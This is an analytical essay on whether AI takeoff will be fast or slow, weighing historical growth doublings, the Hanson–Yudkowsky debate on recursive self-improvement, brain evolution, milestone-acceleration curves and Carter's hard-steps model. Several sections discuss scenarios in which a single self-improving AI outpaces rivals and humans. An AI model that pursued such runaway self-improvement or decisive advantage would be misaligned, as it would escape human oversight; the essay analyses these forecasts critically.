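AI Impacts checked whether past doublings of world product in n years had always followed a doubling in 4n years or less. It found two exceptions, both around the spread of farming:

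- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.

A much later period, 1300 to 1600, was nearly an exception, because output doubled then but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. It still passes the test because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 may also have been recovery, since output fell between 1100 and 1300. The industrial revolution was not an exception.

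So farming is a precedent for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, and industry is a precedent for a slow one. The farming result is weaker because both exceptions depend on the ancient population figures that Garfinkel found so doubtful. Those estimates are thousands of years apart, so they might not show an intermediate doubling. For the older exception, AI Impacts extrapolated from late hunting-era growth to estimate that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. If growth was twice as fast, the older case no longer counts as an exception.

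Even with the smoother precedent, Hanson's illustration is a borderline case between slow and fast takeoff. On the path in the table, the first one-year doubling starts around August 2044, and output grows by only 54% in the four years before that. The first four-year doubling finishes in March 2045, while the one-year doubling is still under way. For a slow takeoff, AI Impacts requires the slower doubling to finish before the faster one begins, so by its reading this is a fast takeoff.

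A takeoff can also pass the test and still be very quick. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output is added to human output and triples every year. If AI output starts at about 1% of human output, the two are about equal four years later, and total output has roughly doubled. A year after that, AI produces about three times as much as humans, and total output has roughly doubled again. With a little growth in human output, this counts as slow, though AI has gone from 1% to about three-quarters of the economy in five years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" here means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could finish sooner than a jumpy one.

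### Warning time in years

Past transitions were slow in calendar years. Farming took millennia and industry took centuries, yet Roodman writes that both revolutions were "hardly foreseen". The people involved had no growth statistics and no earlier transition to compare theirs with, so their failure to foresee the changes is weak evidence about what people could foresee now.

The alarming forecasts come from scaling those durations to a faster economy. If the next transition takes the same share of the latest 19-year doubling time as earlier transitions took of the doubling times before them, it will last between 11 weeks and nine years. But the case for scaling by the previous doubling time is weak. Wheat and barley produce one generation a year, which limited the pace of domestication regardless of how slowly the hunter population had been growing. The pace of industrialization depended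 on how quickly people could build mines, factories and railways.

Hanson's formula instead uses the doubling time of the *new* mode as its unit. A switch as smooth as the one to industry takes about 67 new doublings, and one as sharp as the switch to farming takes 2.6. If the new mode doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks, the smooth switch takes three years and the sharp one six weeks. If it doubles the economy once a year, they take 67 years and 2.6 years. The warning time therefore depends mostly on how fast the new mode grows, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

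A forecaster who accepts the two-week doubling time also can't leave the length of the transition unscaled. A transition lasting four centuries would leave room for thousands of such doublings, and no physical economy could grow that much. A forecaster who expects a much slower new mode doesn't face this problem and could reasonably expect decades of warning.

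## The argument from new forms of optimization

Yudkowsky counts only two great breaks in history so far, the first replicator and the human brain, because those two changed how new designs come about. He leaves out farming and industry. He expects the third break to be an AI that can redesign itself. He and Hanson argued about this in 2008 in blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

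### Search before and after life

Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If someone assembles a car's parts at random, the result will almost never carry a passenger, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of optimization. Natural selection and human design are both optimization processes in this sense, though neither has perfectly consistent goals.

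Before life began, no search built on earlier results. A star that burned for a long time did not pass on its characteristics to other stars. Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of which made them better at copying themselves, and the search continued from those copies. He thinks this cumulative search mattered far more than the amount of material involved. If a few dozen modern cells had replaced the first few tons of replicators, life would have lost nearly all its mass but advanced by billions of years of evolution.

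Animal brains also search for solutions, but what a cat learns is lost when the cat dies. Language, and later writing, let people build on one another's discoveries. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

| Process | What does the searching | What accumulates | How much the results change the search |
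|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, before life | Nothing | Nothing | Not at all |
| Natural selection | Mutation, reproduction and selection | Genes | Rarely, as with cells, DNA and sex |
| People with language | Human brains | Knowledge and tools | A little, through writing and science |
| Self-improving AI | The AI's own program | Knowledge, tools and better programs | Completely |

Yudkowsky leaves out farming and industry because they didn't change the human brain. He gives farming some credit for supporting a hundred times as many people, some of whom could specialize, but admits he hadn't thought of it as a major innovation.

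### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. How fast new designs appear depends on the process that searches for them.
2. When a better process begins, the pace of the old one is a poor guide to what follows.
3. Until now, the searcher has hardly changed while its products improved.
4. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the searcher, and each improvement would help it find the next.
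5. The returns on such improvements are large enough to carry the AI well past human ability.
6. The first AI to reach this point would leave its rivals behind, as the first replicator and the human species did.

How quickly a system can improve itself depends heavily on the returns to effort. Let w be the total effort spent improving the system, and I(w) its resulting ability. While outside programmers supply effort at a constant rate, w grows linearly. Once the system supplies the effort itself, dw/dt = c·I(w), where c is a constant.

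| Returns to effort | I(w) | What happens once the system improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | log w | Ability grows more and more slowly |
| Constant | w | Ability grows exponentially |
| Increasing | w² | Ability grows hyperbolically |

The constant c matters too, because exponential growth can be slow. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but the reactor's output doubled only every two minutes because a few neutrons emerged with a delay. If all of them had emerged at once, the same 1.0006 would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI can reinvest its gains immediately if it improves by rewriting its program, but not if it has to wait for new chip factories.

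The past cases support the claim about a single winner less strongly than its wording suggests. Yudkowsky himself says that evolution took over the world, rather than the first replicator, which has few copies left. Its descendants have competed with and eaten one another ever since. The human species likewise consisted of many people with different aims. In both cases a new kind of thing displaced older kinds, but no single agent ended up in control. The first replicator may also have had early rivals, since common ancestry shows only that none of their descendants survive.

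### Testing the categories

Hanson's main objection is that anyone can invent a new way to divide up history, so people should test their categories on familiar cases before trusting them on a strange one. When companies ask him whether prediction markets can forecast the distant future, he says yes, but tells them to check the method on many short-term forecasts first. He prefers the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers have used them on other cases, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts himself.

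Hanson tried to test them anyway. If changes to the search process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He lists five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, chains of simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction in complex cells, and animals. Perhaps two of these changed the search process, and none introduced a wholly new one. Growth also sped up by similar factors with the first humans, farming and industry, though only the first humans brought a new optimizer. Hanson also finds it implausible that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers grow crops. Writing also came thousands of years after farming began.

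Yudkowsky replies that the right measure is how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which is hard to infer from fossils, rather than population or output. A new type of wolf that used 10% more energy and hunted 20% better would replace the old type, yet the same territory might then support fewer wolves. He also denies claiming that only changes to the search process matter. He argues that an ordinary innovation can have enormous effects by making many others possible, and he sees little change in evolution's method between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans.

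These are fair answers, but they leave little in the historical record that could count against the theory. When Yudkowsky went through the major events, he called it a matter of taste whether cells changed the search process, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. Hanson said that if the theory didn't connect to history, he hoped it connected to some other data. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a loose fit because he asked only easy questions, such as whether the returns fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff. That question doesn't look easy, since nobody had measured the returns.

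Yudkowsky gives a better reply by asking how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed. Hanson concedes that some observers might not have had enough evidence. Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* makes this point through a dialogue in which a sceptic who has only seen evolution finds it absurd that brains could design complex machines within centuries. One reader objects that this shows that radical change is possible, but not that it is probable. The sceptic would also have been right about nearly every other new organ that evolved.

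Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never became radically more productive. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky finds the comparison bewildering, because a mouse doesn't improve the brain of the person using it. The case still bears on AI because, as Hanson says, a system that is free to change its own program may not know which changes would help.

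### What growing brains show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large comes from the brains of hominids, here meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that better-organized brains made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may use so much more lighting when it becomes more efficient that they spend more on it in total.

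He also argues that if improvements had become ten times harder, the evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* should have taken much longer than the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative. By his dates, the later stage took 1.8 million years and the earlier one took 3.2 million.

There are two problems with this. Fossil names don't mark equal steps in ability, and selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could hide growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population size. The table assumes 500,000 individuals and 25-year generations.

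| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.03% would take longer to spread through the population than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the individual mutations that improved human brains must have had much larger advantages.

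This argument puts a lower limit on the gains in fitness, but it is less informative about gains in ability. A slightly cleverer person might attract more mates or outwit more rivals, and so have many more children, without being much better at solving new problems. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection as a possible exception but thinks that finding diminishing returns requires a contrived reading of the evidence. The exception seems less contrived for a species whose members compete mainly with one another.

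The returns on larger brains may also have depended on circumstances. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes a dramatic increase in brain size with *Homo erectus*, alongside specialized stone handaxes and signs of coordinated hunting. It raises the question of why the intelligence of great apes increased only moderately, and considers whether life on the savanna and a diet with more meat explain the difference.

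Much of the human advantage may also come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate, and a species can acquire that ability only once. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, because they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another the way AIs could. But he grants that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than everything after it.

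The growth of brains is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about what lies beyond, and Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little from it about the size of the returns. Even if returns stayed constant, so that the equation above gave exponential growth, we couldn't estimate the growth rate from fossils.

### Why apes may mislead

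Christiano thinks it is misleading to compare humans with chimpanzees to argue that AI might jump from nearly useless to superhuman. The comparison suggests that a few changes can make a large difference, since human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan but only humans have gone to the Moon. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". Chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, because nothing had previously favoured such changes. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is much smaller at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for.

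Animal breeding offers a rough parallel. Breeders who began selecting dairy cattle for running speed would probably see large gains at first, because nobody had selected cattle for speed before, but racehorse breeders shouldn't expect the same. AI developers are more like racehorse breeders, because they select for useful abilities from the start. A program that is half as good as a human engineer is already worth money, so its developers look for easy improvements long before it matches the engineer. On this view, AI should become useful earlier and improve more smoothly than the history of apes suggests.

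The objection depends on developers finding most of the easy improvements. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes existed and says the question is whether human engineers would miss the equivalent ones in AI. They might miss some, particularly changes that help only in combination. But engineers can plan combinations, which natural selection can't. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which rarely evolved because half a wheel is no use. He expects engineers to find each stage of intelligence easier to build than evolution did, and would be astonished if they reached the level of *Homo erectus* and then took as long again to reach the human level. This is a reason to expect fast progress, but not to expect a sudden jump.

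A later version of the argument compares AI training to evolution. Evolution produced human learning, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could, so training might produce a learner inside the AI that gains abilities faster than training can. Pope rejects this use of human history in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

Christiano's objection leaves open how capable AI will become. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that people do science with a general reasoning ability that evolved for survival, and concludes that AI systems built specifically for research could have a large advantage. The two views are compatible, because developers who aim directly at research ability may improve it steadily and still go far beyond what people can do.

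### Whether rivals could keep up

Hanson agrees that some past innovations left the losers with almost nothing. Rival forms of life, if there were any, have vanished without trace, and humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. But the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads, which Hanson thinks was mainly because their innovations leaked to others. People could copy their neighbours' crops, and other countries could copy British machines, but chimpanzees couldn't copy a better brain because useful genes don't pass between the species.

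He expects AI to be more like industry. In the scenario he considers most likely, companies build software copies of human brains, and the leader is hardly more than a year ahead of its closest competitor. The lead would be longer if progress depended on a few crucial insights or if companies kept their work secret, and shorter if they shared standards and suppliers or if progress required many small improvements.

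Yudkowsky accepts that leaks explain why no country has pulled far ahead of the rest. When he wrote in 2013, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, because China could import existing knowledge. But he expects AI projects to be more like separate species, with designs so different that one project couldn't easily use another's improvements. If returns are very high, a project that is seven days ahead might improve so much in that week that it could stop its rivals from catching up. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, adds that a project could copy one loyal worker thousands of times, and that the copies would keep secrets and cooperate better than any human cartel. Hanson doubts this, because twins fight and ideological movements split.

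By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would make AI designs more alike. He still expected one project to win, but no longer considered widely shared gains completely unthinkable.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they have different recipients of AI improvements in mind. Yudkowsky argues in the comments under *Surprised by Brains* that if AI companies can copy one another, no company gets far ahead, but people still can't install a better algorithm in their own brains. The barrier between AIs and humans could then resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees, even with dozens of competing AIs. In Hanson's scenario, people benefit largely by owning the machines, so those who own none gain little.

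### AI development up to late 2026

So far the leading AI companies have close rivals, as Hanson expected. On 17 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). Six days later, both companies released proofs of the same famous conjecture, Anthropic first, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s.

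Trained models also spread quickly. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes American companies adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. A company that downloads a model gets the results of its training without working out how to train it.

Methods may spread more slowly than models. The independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026). Sarma and colleagues point out that a rapid takeoff could happen inside laboratories before AI is widely used in the economy. Rankings of released models could then miss a laboratory's growing lead.

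Gains in AI capabilities have been mostly steady, with some jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that one Anthropic model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That is a real jump, but far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would count against his view. He thought programmers were unlikely to bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI driving its own improvement, and that such an AI shouldn't then keep improving smoothly to well above human level without an intelligence explosion. AI has since gone well beyond average human ability in mathematics through successive models that companies trained, and no single system has redesigned itself and become far more capable than the others.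 This counts against his account of how AI would reach human level. It is weaker evidence about what comes next, because AI now does part of the research that produces its successors.

Hanson's view has also had problems. He expected brain copies to arrive before other human-level AI, and they haven't. Yudkowsky understood him to expect many specialized AIs, but the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models.

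The disagreement over whether there will be a single winner should become easier to test as AI takes over more of the research. If returns are as high as Yudkowsky expects, the leading developer's advantage should start to grow, even though rivals can study its products. If leaks matter as much as Hanson expects, the leaders should stay within about a year of one another while they all speed up.

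## Whether the transitions have been coming faster

Kurzweil's version of the argument uses only the dates of milestones, which seem to come closer and closer together. It doesn't require growth rates or a theory of how new designs arise. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that this trend will culminate around 2045.

### Shrinking gaps

For each milestone, Kurzweil plotted how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them stand for equal multiples of time. The points fall close to a straight line. One of the plots uses 27 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis and reprinted in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018). The table shows every third milestone from the origin of life onwards, with times measured back from 2000.

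| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| Vertebrates, land plants, insects | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First primates, end of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 48% |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 38% |
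| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Transistor, DNA structure, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

A gap is usually about half the time from the milestone to the present. If that fraction were constant, the points would lie exactly on a straight line.

Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic. He divided one by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year, and found that the rate in year t was very close to:

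rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

By this formula, milestones came about once every thousand years in AD 29 and once a century in 1829, and would come infinitely often in 2029. The physicist Alexander Panov had independently listed 20 "biospheric revolutions". Korotayev's fit to that list has a similar constant, 1.886, and reaches infinity in 2027, the same year as von Foerster's formula for population.

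Panov himself estimated that each phase of history was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. At that pace, the phases would have shrunk to nothing in 2004. The two methods give dates 23 years apart for essentially the same list.

Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in the 2020s. World population stopped following its hyperbolic trend in the early 1970s, decades before that trend's singular date, and he thinks the pace of milestones has begun to fall in the same way. He interprets the singular date as roughly the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

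### Modis's different conclusion

Modis compiled the data for Kurzweil's plot but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes all milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. On the list above, this oddly implies that the group with the transistor and DNA added 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, only because the next milestone followed so much sooner.

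Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve, which eventually levels off. He kept the logistic curve, which implied that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data points could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

Twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. Whether this counts against Kurzweil depends on what qualifies as a milestone. A defender of the exponential curve could nominate the smartphone (2007) or the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis later counted AI as a milestone comparable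 to the Internet and expected the next one in 2050–2052.

That forecast uses a new list of 14 human milestones, from fire to AI, which Modis (2026) dates in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, ending with AI in 2023. No gap on the list is longer than the one before it, so the predicted downturn comes from the bell-shaped curve Modis chose to fit, not from the data. The curve peaks just after the last data point and implies a gap of about 27 years after AI, which puts the next milestone at about 2050. On average, though, each gap is 2.2 times shorter than the previous one. If that continued, the next milestone would come around 2036.

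Modis has some evidence of slowing, since the gaps shrank less than usual in the last two steps. But if he had dated AI from 2012, when a neural network first won the main image-recognition contest, the last gap would be 17 years and most of the slowing would disappear. He has also changed his dates for older events. His earlier list has *Homo sapiens* appearing 555,000 years ago and fire 325,000 years ago, while his new list has fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

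*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of well-known AI systems. It concluded that the current wave would move fastest around 2024 and fade by 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. In November 2026, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This doesn't strictly refute the paper, which counted systems rather than measuring their abilities, but it suggests that the paper's curve is a poor guide to AI progress.

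### How selection produces a straight line

Suppose that something important has happened every ten years for the last million years, so the true rate has never changed. A historian can't list 100,000 events, and knows much more about recent ones, so lists these:

| Years ago | Years to the next listed event | Important events left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 89,999 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 8,999 |
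| 10,000 | 9,000 | 899 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 89 |
| 100 | 90 | 8 |
| 10 | – | – |

The gap after each event is 90% of the time from that event to the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. In Korotayev's form, the rate is 1.1 divided by the number of years ago, and the singular date is today. If the historian halves the time to the present at each step instead of dividing it by ten, the constant becomes 2, about the same as Korotayev's. The line would look the same even if important events had become rarer over time, as long as there was one to pick near each date.

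Real lists have similar features, although their authors don't choose dates this mechanically. Modis puts vertebrates, land plants, the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles into a single milestone, but gives the twentieth century three. His list also follows human ancestry, and any list that traces one living species will cover its recent relatives in more detail, so his includes the first orangutan but nothing comparable from the history of beetles.

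Korotayev's reported R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, is less impressive than it looks because his data span more than eight powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, even large errors are small compared with that range. If the gaps typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of 1.5, R² would still be about 0.995.

The singular date is also less informative than it seems, because it depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving it by 30 years changes its distance from the invention of farming by only 0.3%, and its distance from the first animals hardly changes. Someone who chose milestones in the same way in 1500 would probably have found a singularity not long after that.

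### Whether combining lists helps

Modis tried to reduce the effect of personal judgement by combining thirteen sets of milestones. According to the blog post *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, twelve came from other sources and one was his own. Averaging helps when one author gives too much weight to dinosaurs and another to printing presses, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the authors share, which could arise because they were all looking back from about the same date.

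Korotayev makes a better case. He had serious doubts about such lists until he found that Modis and Panov, who had no sources in common, had produced nearly the same formula. But their lists contain largely different events. Only the origin of life has essentially the same name and date on both, and Korotayev himself finds the correlation very weak between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. If history had a small number of obvious turning points, independent authors should mostly pick the same ones. Modis and Panov instead picked different events with similar spacing, which is what a shared habit of selection would produce.

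The number of steps in Panov's list largely explains his factor of 2.67. The list goes from 4 billion years ago to 50 years ago in 18 steps, so if each step divides the time remaining until the singular date by the same factor, that factor has to be about 2.7. Korotayev also cites a finding that, during human history, population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. This adds little evidence, because population followed a hyperbola with the same singular date. If each revolution is 2.7 times closer to that date than the last, population must have grown 2.7 times in between.

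Acceleration may still be real. Growth in population and output sped up around the industrial revolution, and we can see that without choosing milestones. For earlier periods, a better test would be to set the criterion for choosing milestones before looking at their dates. Mills and colleagues do something close to this with the five events that researchers most often propose as improbable steps towards humans: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These events are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The gaps show no sign of the steady shrinking in Kurzweil's plot.

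### Why improbable steps look evenly spaced

Even spacing might mean that evolution takes a bit less than a billion years to produce something really new. A 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter leads to a different explanation.

Carter began with the observation that intelligent life took over 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is similar to the Sun's total lifetime of about 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason why these times should be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should find themselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter preferred this second explanation, which relies on observer selection because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe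 how long it took.

In Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a hard step is an essential step that is unlikely to happen in the time available. *Great Filter* quotes Hanson's illustration of such steps, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In those that succeed, the first two locks take about their usual times, but the last two take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and another 0.24 hours are left at the end.

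The mathematics is simple for two hard steps. Let T be the length of the habitable window, and let a and b be the average waiting times for the steps, both much longer than T. The probability density that the first step takes time t₁ and the second then takes t₂ is:

(1/a)·e^(−t₁/a) × (1/b)·e^(−t₂/b)

In a successful history, t₁ and t₂ are much smaller than a and b, so both exponentials are close to 1. That leaves 1/(ab), which doesn't depend on t₁ or t₂. Every way of fitting the steps into the window is therefore equally likely, as if someone had dropped two points at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into three parts, each with an average length of T/3. With n steps there are n + 1 parts, each averaging T/(n + 1).

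For example, suppose planets stay habitable for 5 billion years, the first step takes 50 billion years on average and the second takes 5,000 billion. The chance that both happen in time is about T²/(2ab), or 1 in 20,000. On the planets where both do, the steps come after about 1.7 and 3.3 billion years on average, and 1.7 billion years remain. If the second step took a million times longer on average, the chance of success would fall to 1 in 20 billion, but the average dates would barely change. An observer who measures the gap between the steps therefore learns something about the length of the habitable period and the number of steps, but almost nothing about how long the second step normally takes.

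Watson (2025) stresses in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that single histories vary a lot around these averages. In the example, the first step has a 19% chance of happening within the first half billion years. The early appearance of life on Earth is therefore only weak evidence that life starts easily.

The model also implies that the number of hard steps is roughly the time already used divided by the time left. When Carter thought Earth had 5 billion years left, this gave one or two steps. Later climate models cut that estimate to about a billion years, and his 2007 update raised the number of steps to five or six. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* uses an estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion years left and gets one or two again.

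### What the dates imply about rarity

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the steps in advance and used their dates to infer how hard each one was. The usual calculation assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. In their main example, Earth is habitable from 4.2 billion years ago until a billion years from now. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence about now.

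Before looking at the dates, they treated every order of magnitude for a step's average waiting time as equally plausible, from the time it takes a bacterium to divide to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates and corrected for observer selection by dividing by the probability that all the steps would finish in time. The table shows how much weight they put on waiting times that would give a planet like Earth a reasonable chance of completing every step.

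| Steps included | Chance above 1%: before dates | After dates | Chance above 1 in a trillion: before dates | After dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 51% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The dates count strongly against quick steps. If complex cells usually evolved within 100 million years, it would be strange that they took 2 billion. But the dates can't distinguish a step that usually takes a trillion years from one that takes a million times longer, because they would look the same in the histories where either step succeeds. The estimated rarity of intelligent life therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions. With three steps, the analysis must rule out average waiting times above about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the probability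 on planets having more than a 10% chance of success. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unreasonably low, given how little anyone knows about these events.

The result also depends on whether one accepts the self-indication assumption, a philosophical principle that gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. If it is correct, the model favours steps that happen quickly and reliably. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set it aside partly because it would also make an infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence.

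Observer selection might even make the gaps between transitions shrink. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models disasters that can undo a step. If these disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present in the histories where all of them are completed. So shrinking gaps, even in an unbiased list of milestones, wouldn't prove that evolution had become faster.

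### The environmental alternative

Mills and colleagues accept that the spacing fits the hard-steps model but think there may have been no hard steps at all. They first question whether the steps were unique. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. The first lineage to make it may also have taken the available space, or changed the environment so that nothing could repeat it. For example, life eventually added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. They cite a 2006 study by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found that supposedly unique innovations are more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. This would be expected if evidence of other origins had disappeared.

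They also question Carter's assumption that nothing delayed evolution. Complex cells probably needed some oxygen, which the atmosphere lacked for the first 52% of Earth's history. People need more than half of today's oxygen level, which Earth has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years. On this account, people appeared late because Earth was not suitable for them earlier.

Part of the question is then whether the rise of oxygen was itself improbable. It depended on photosynthesis, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that if it was improbable, a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which two later steps had to wait for oxygen. Shorter waiting times became more plausible, but there was still over 60% probability that intelligent life had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. That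 figure again depends on the starting assumptions, so it doesn't refute Mills and colleagues. They don't claim to have refuted Carter either.

Watson combines the two explanations by adding delays after a hard step, during which the next one can't happen because the planet is still changing. With a total delay of D, the expected date of the last of n steps is (nT + D)/(n + 1). Without delays, the date of human origins fits four hard steps best. With delays of 1.5 billion years, it fits two or three, including the origin of humans. Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, though he also considers it defensible that there were no hard steps. Telescope observations may eventually help settle the question, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps, and very rare if photosynthesis was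 one.

### Steps that happened many times

Multicellular life is easier to assess. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that it evolved independently more than 40 times. Humans needed only one of those origins, so the others are largely free of observer selection and show that the step isn't astronomically improbable. If the 40 origins fell within the last 1.6 billion years or so, there was one about every 40 million years on average across all lineages. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the complex cell, because it has only one known origin and humans could not have evolved without it.

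But the number of origins depends on how narrowly a transition is described, and almost any event is unique under a narrow enough description. Mills and colleagues report that at least four other lineages have bodies comparable in complexity to those of animals, but that only animals are built from cells that can swallow other cells. The origin of animals is therefore unique if the description includes this trait, but is otherwise one of several origins of complex bodies.

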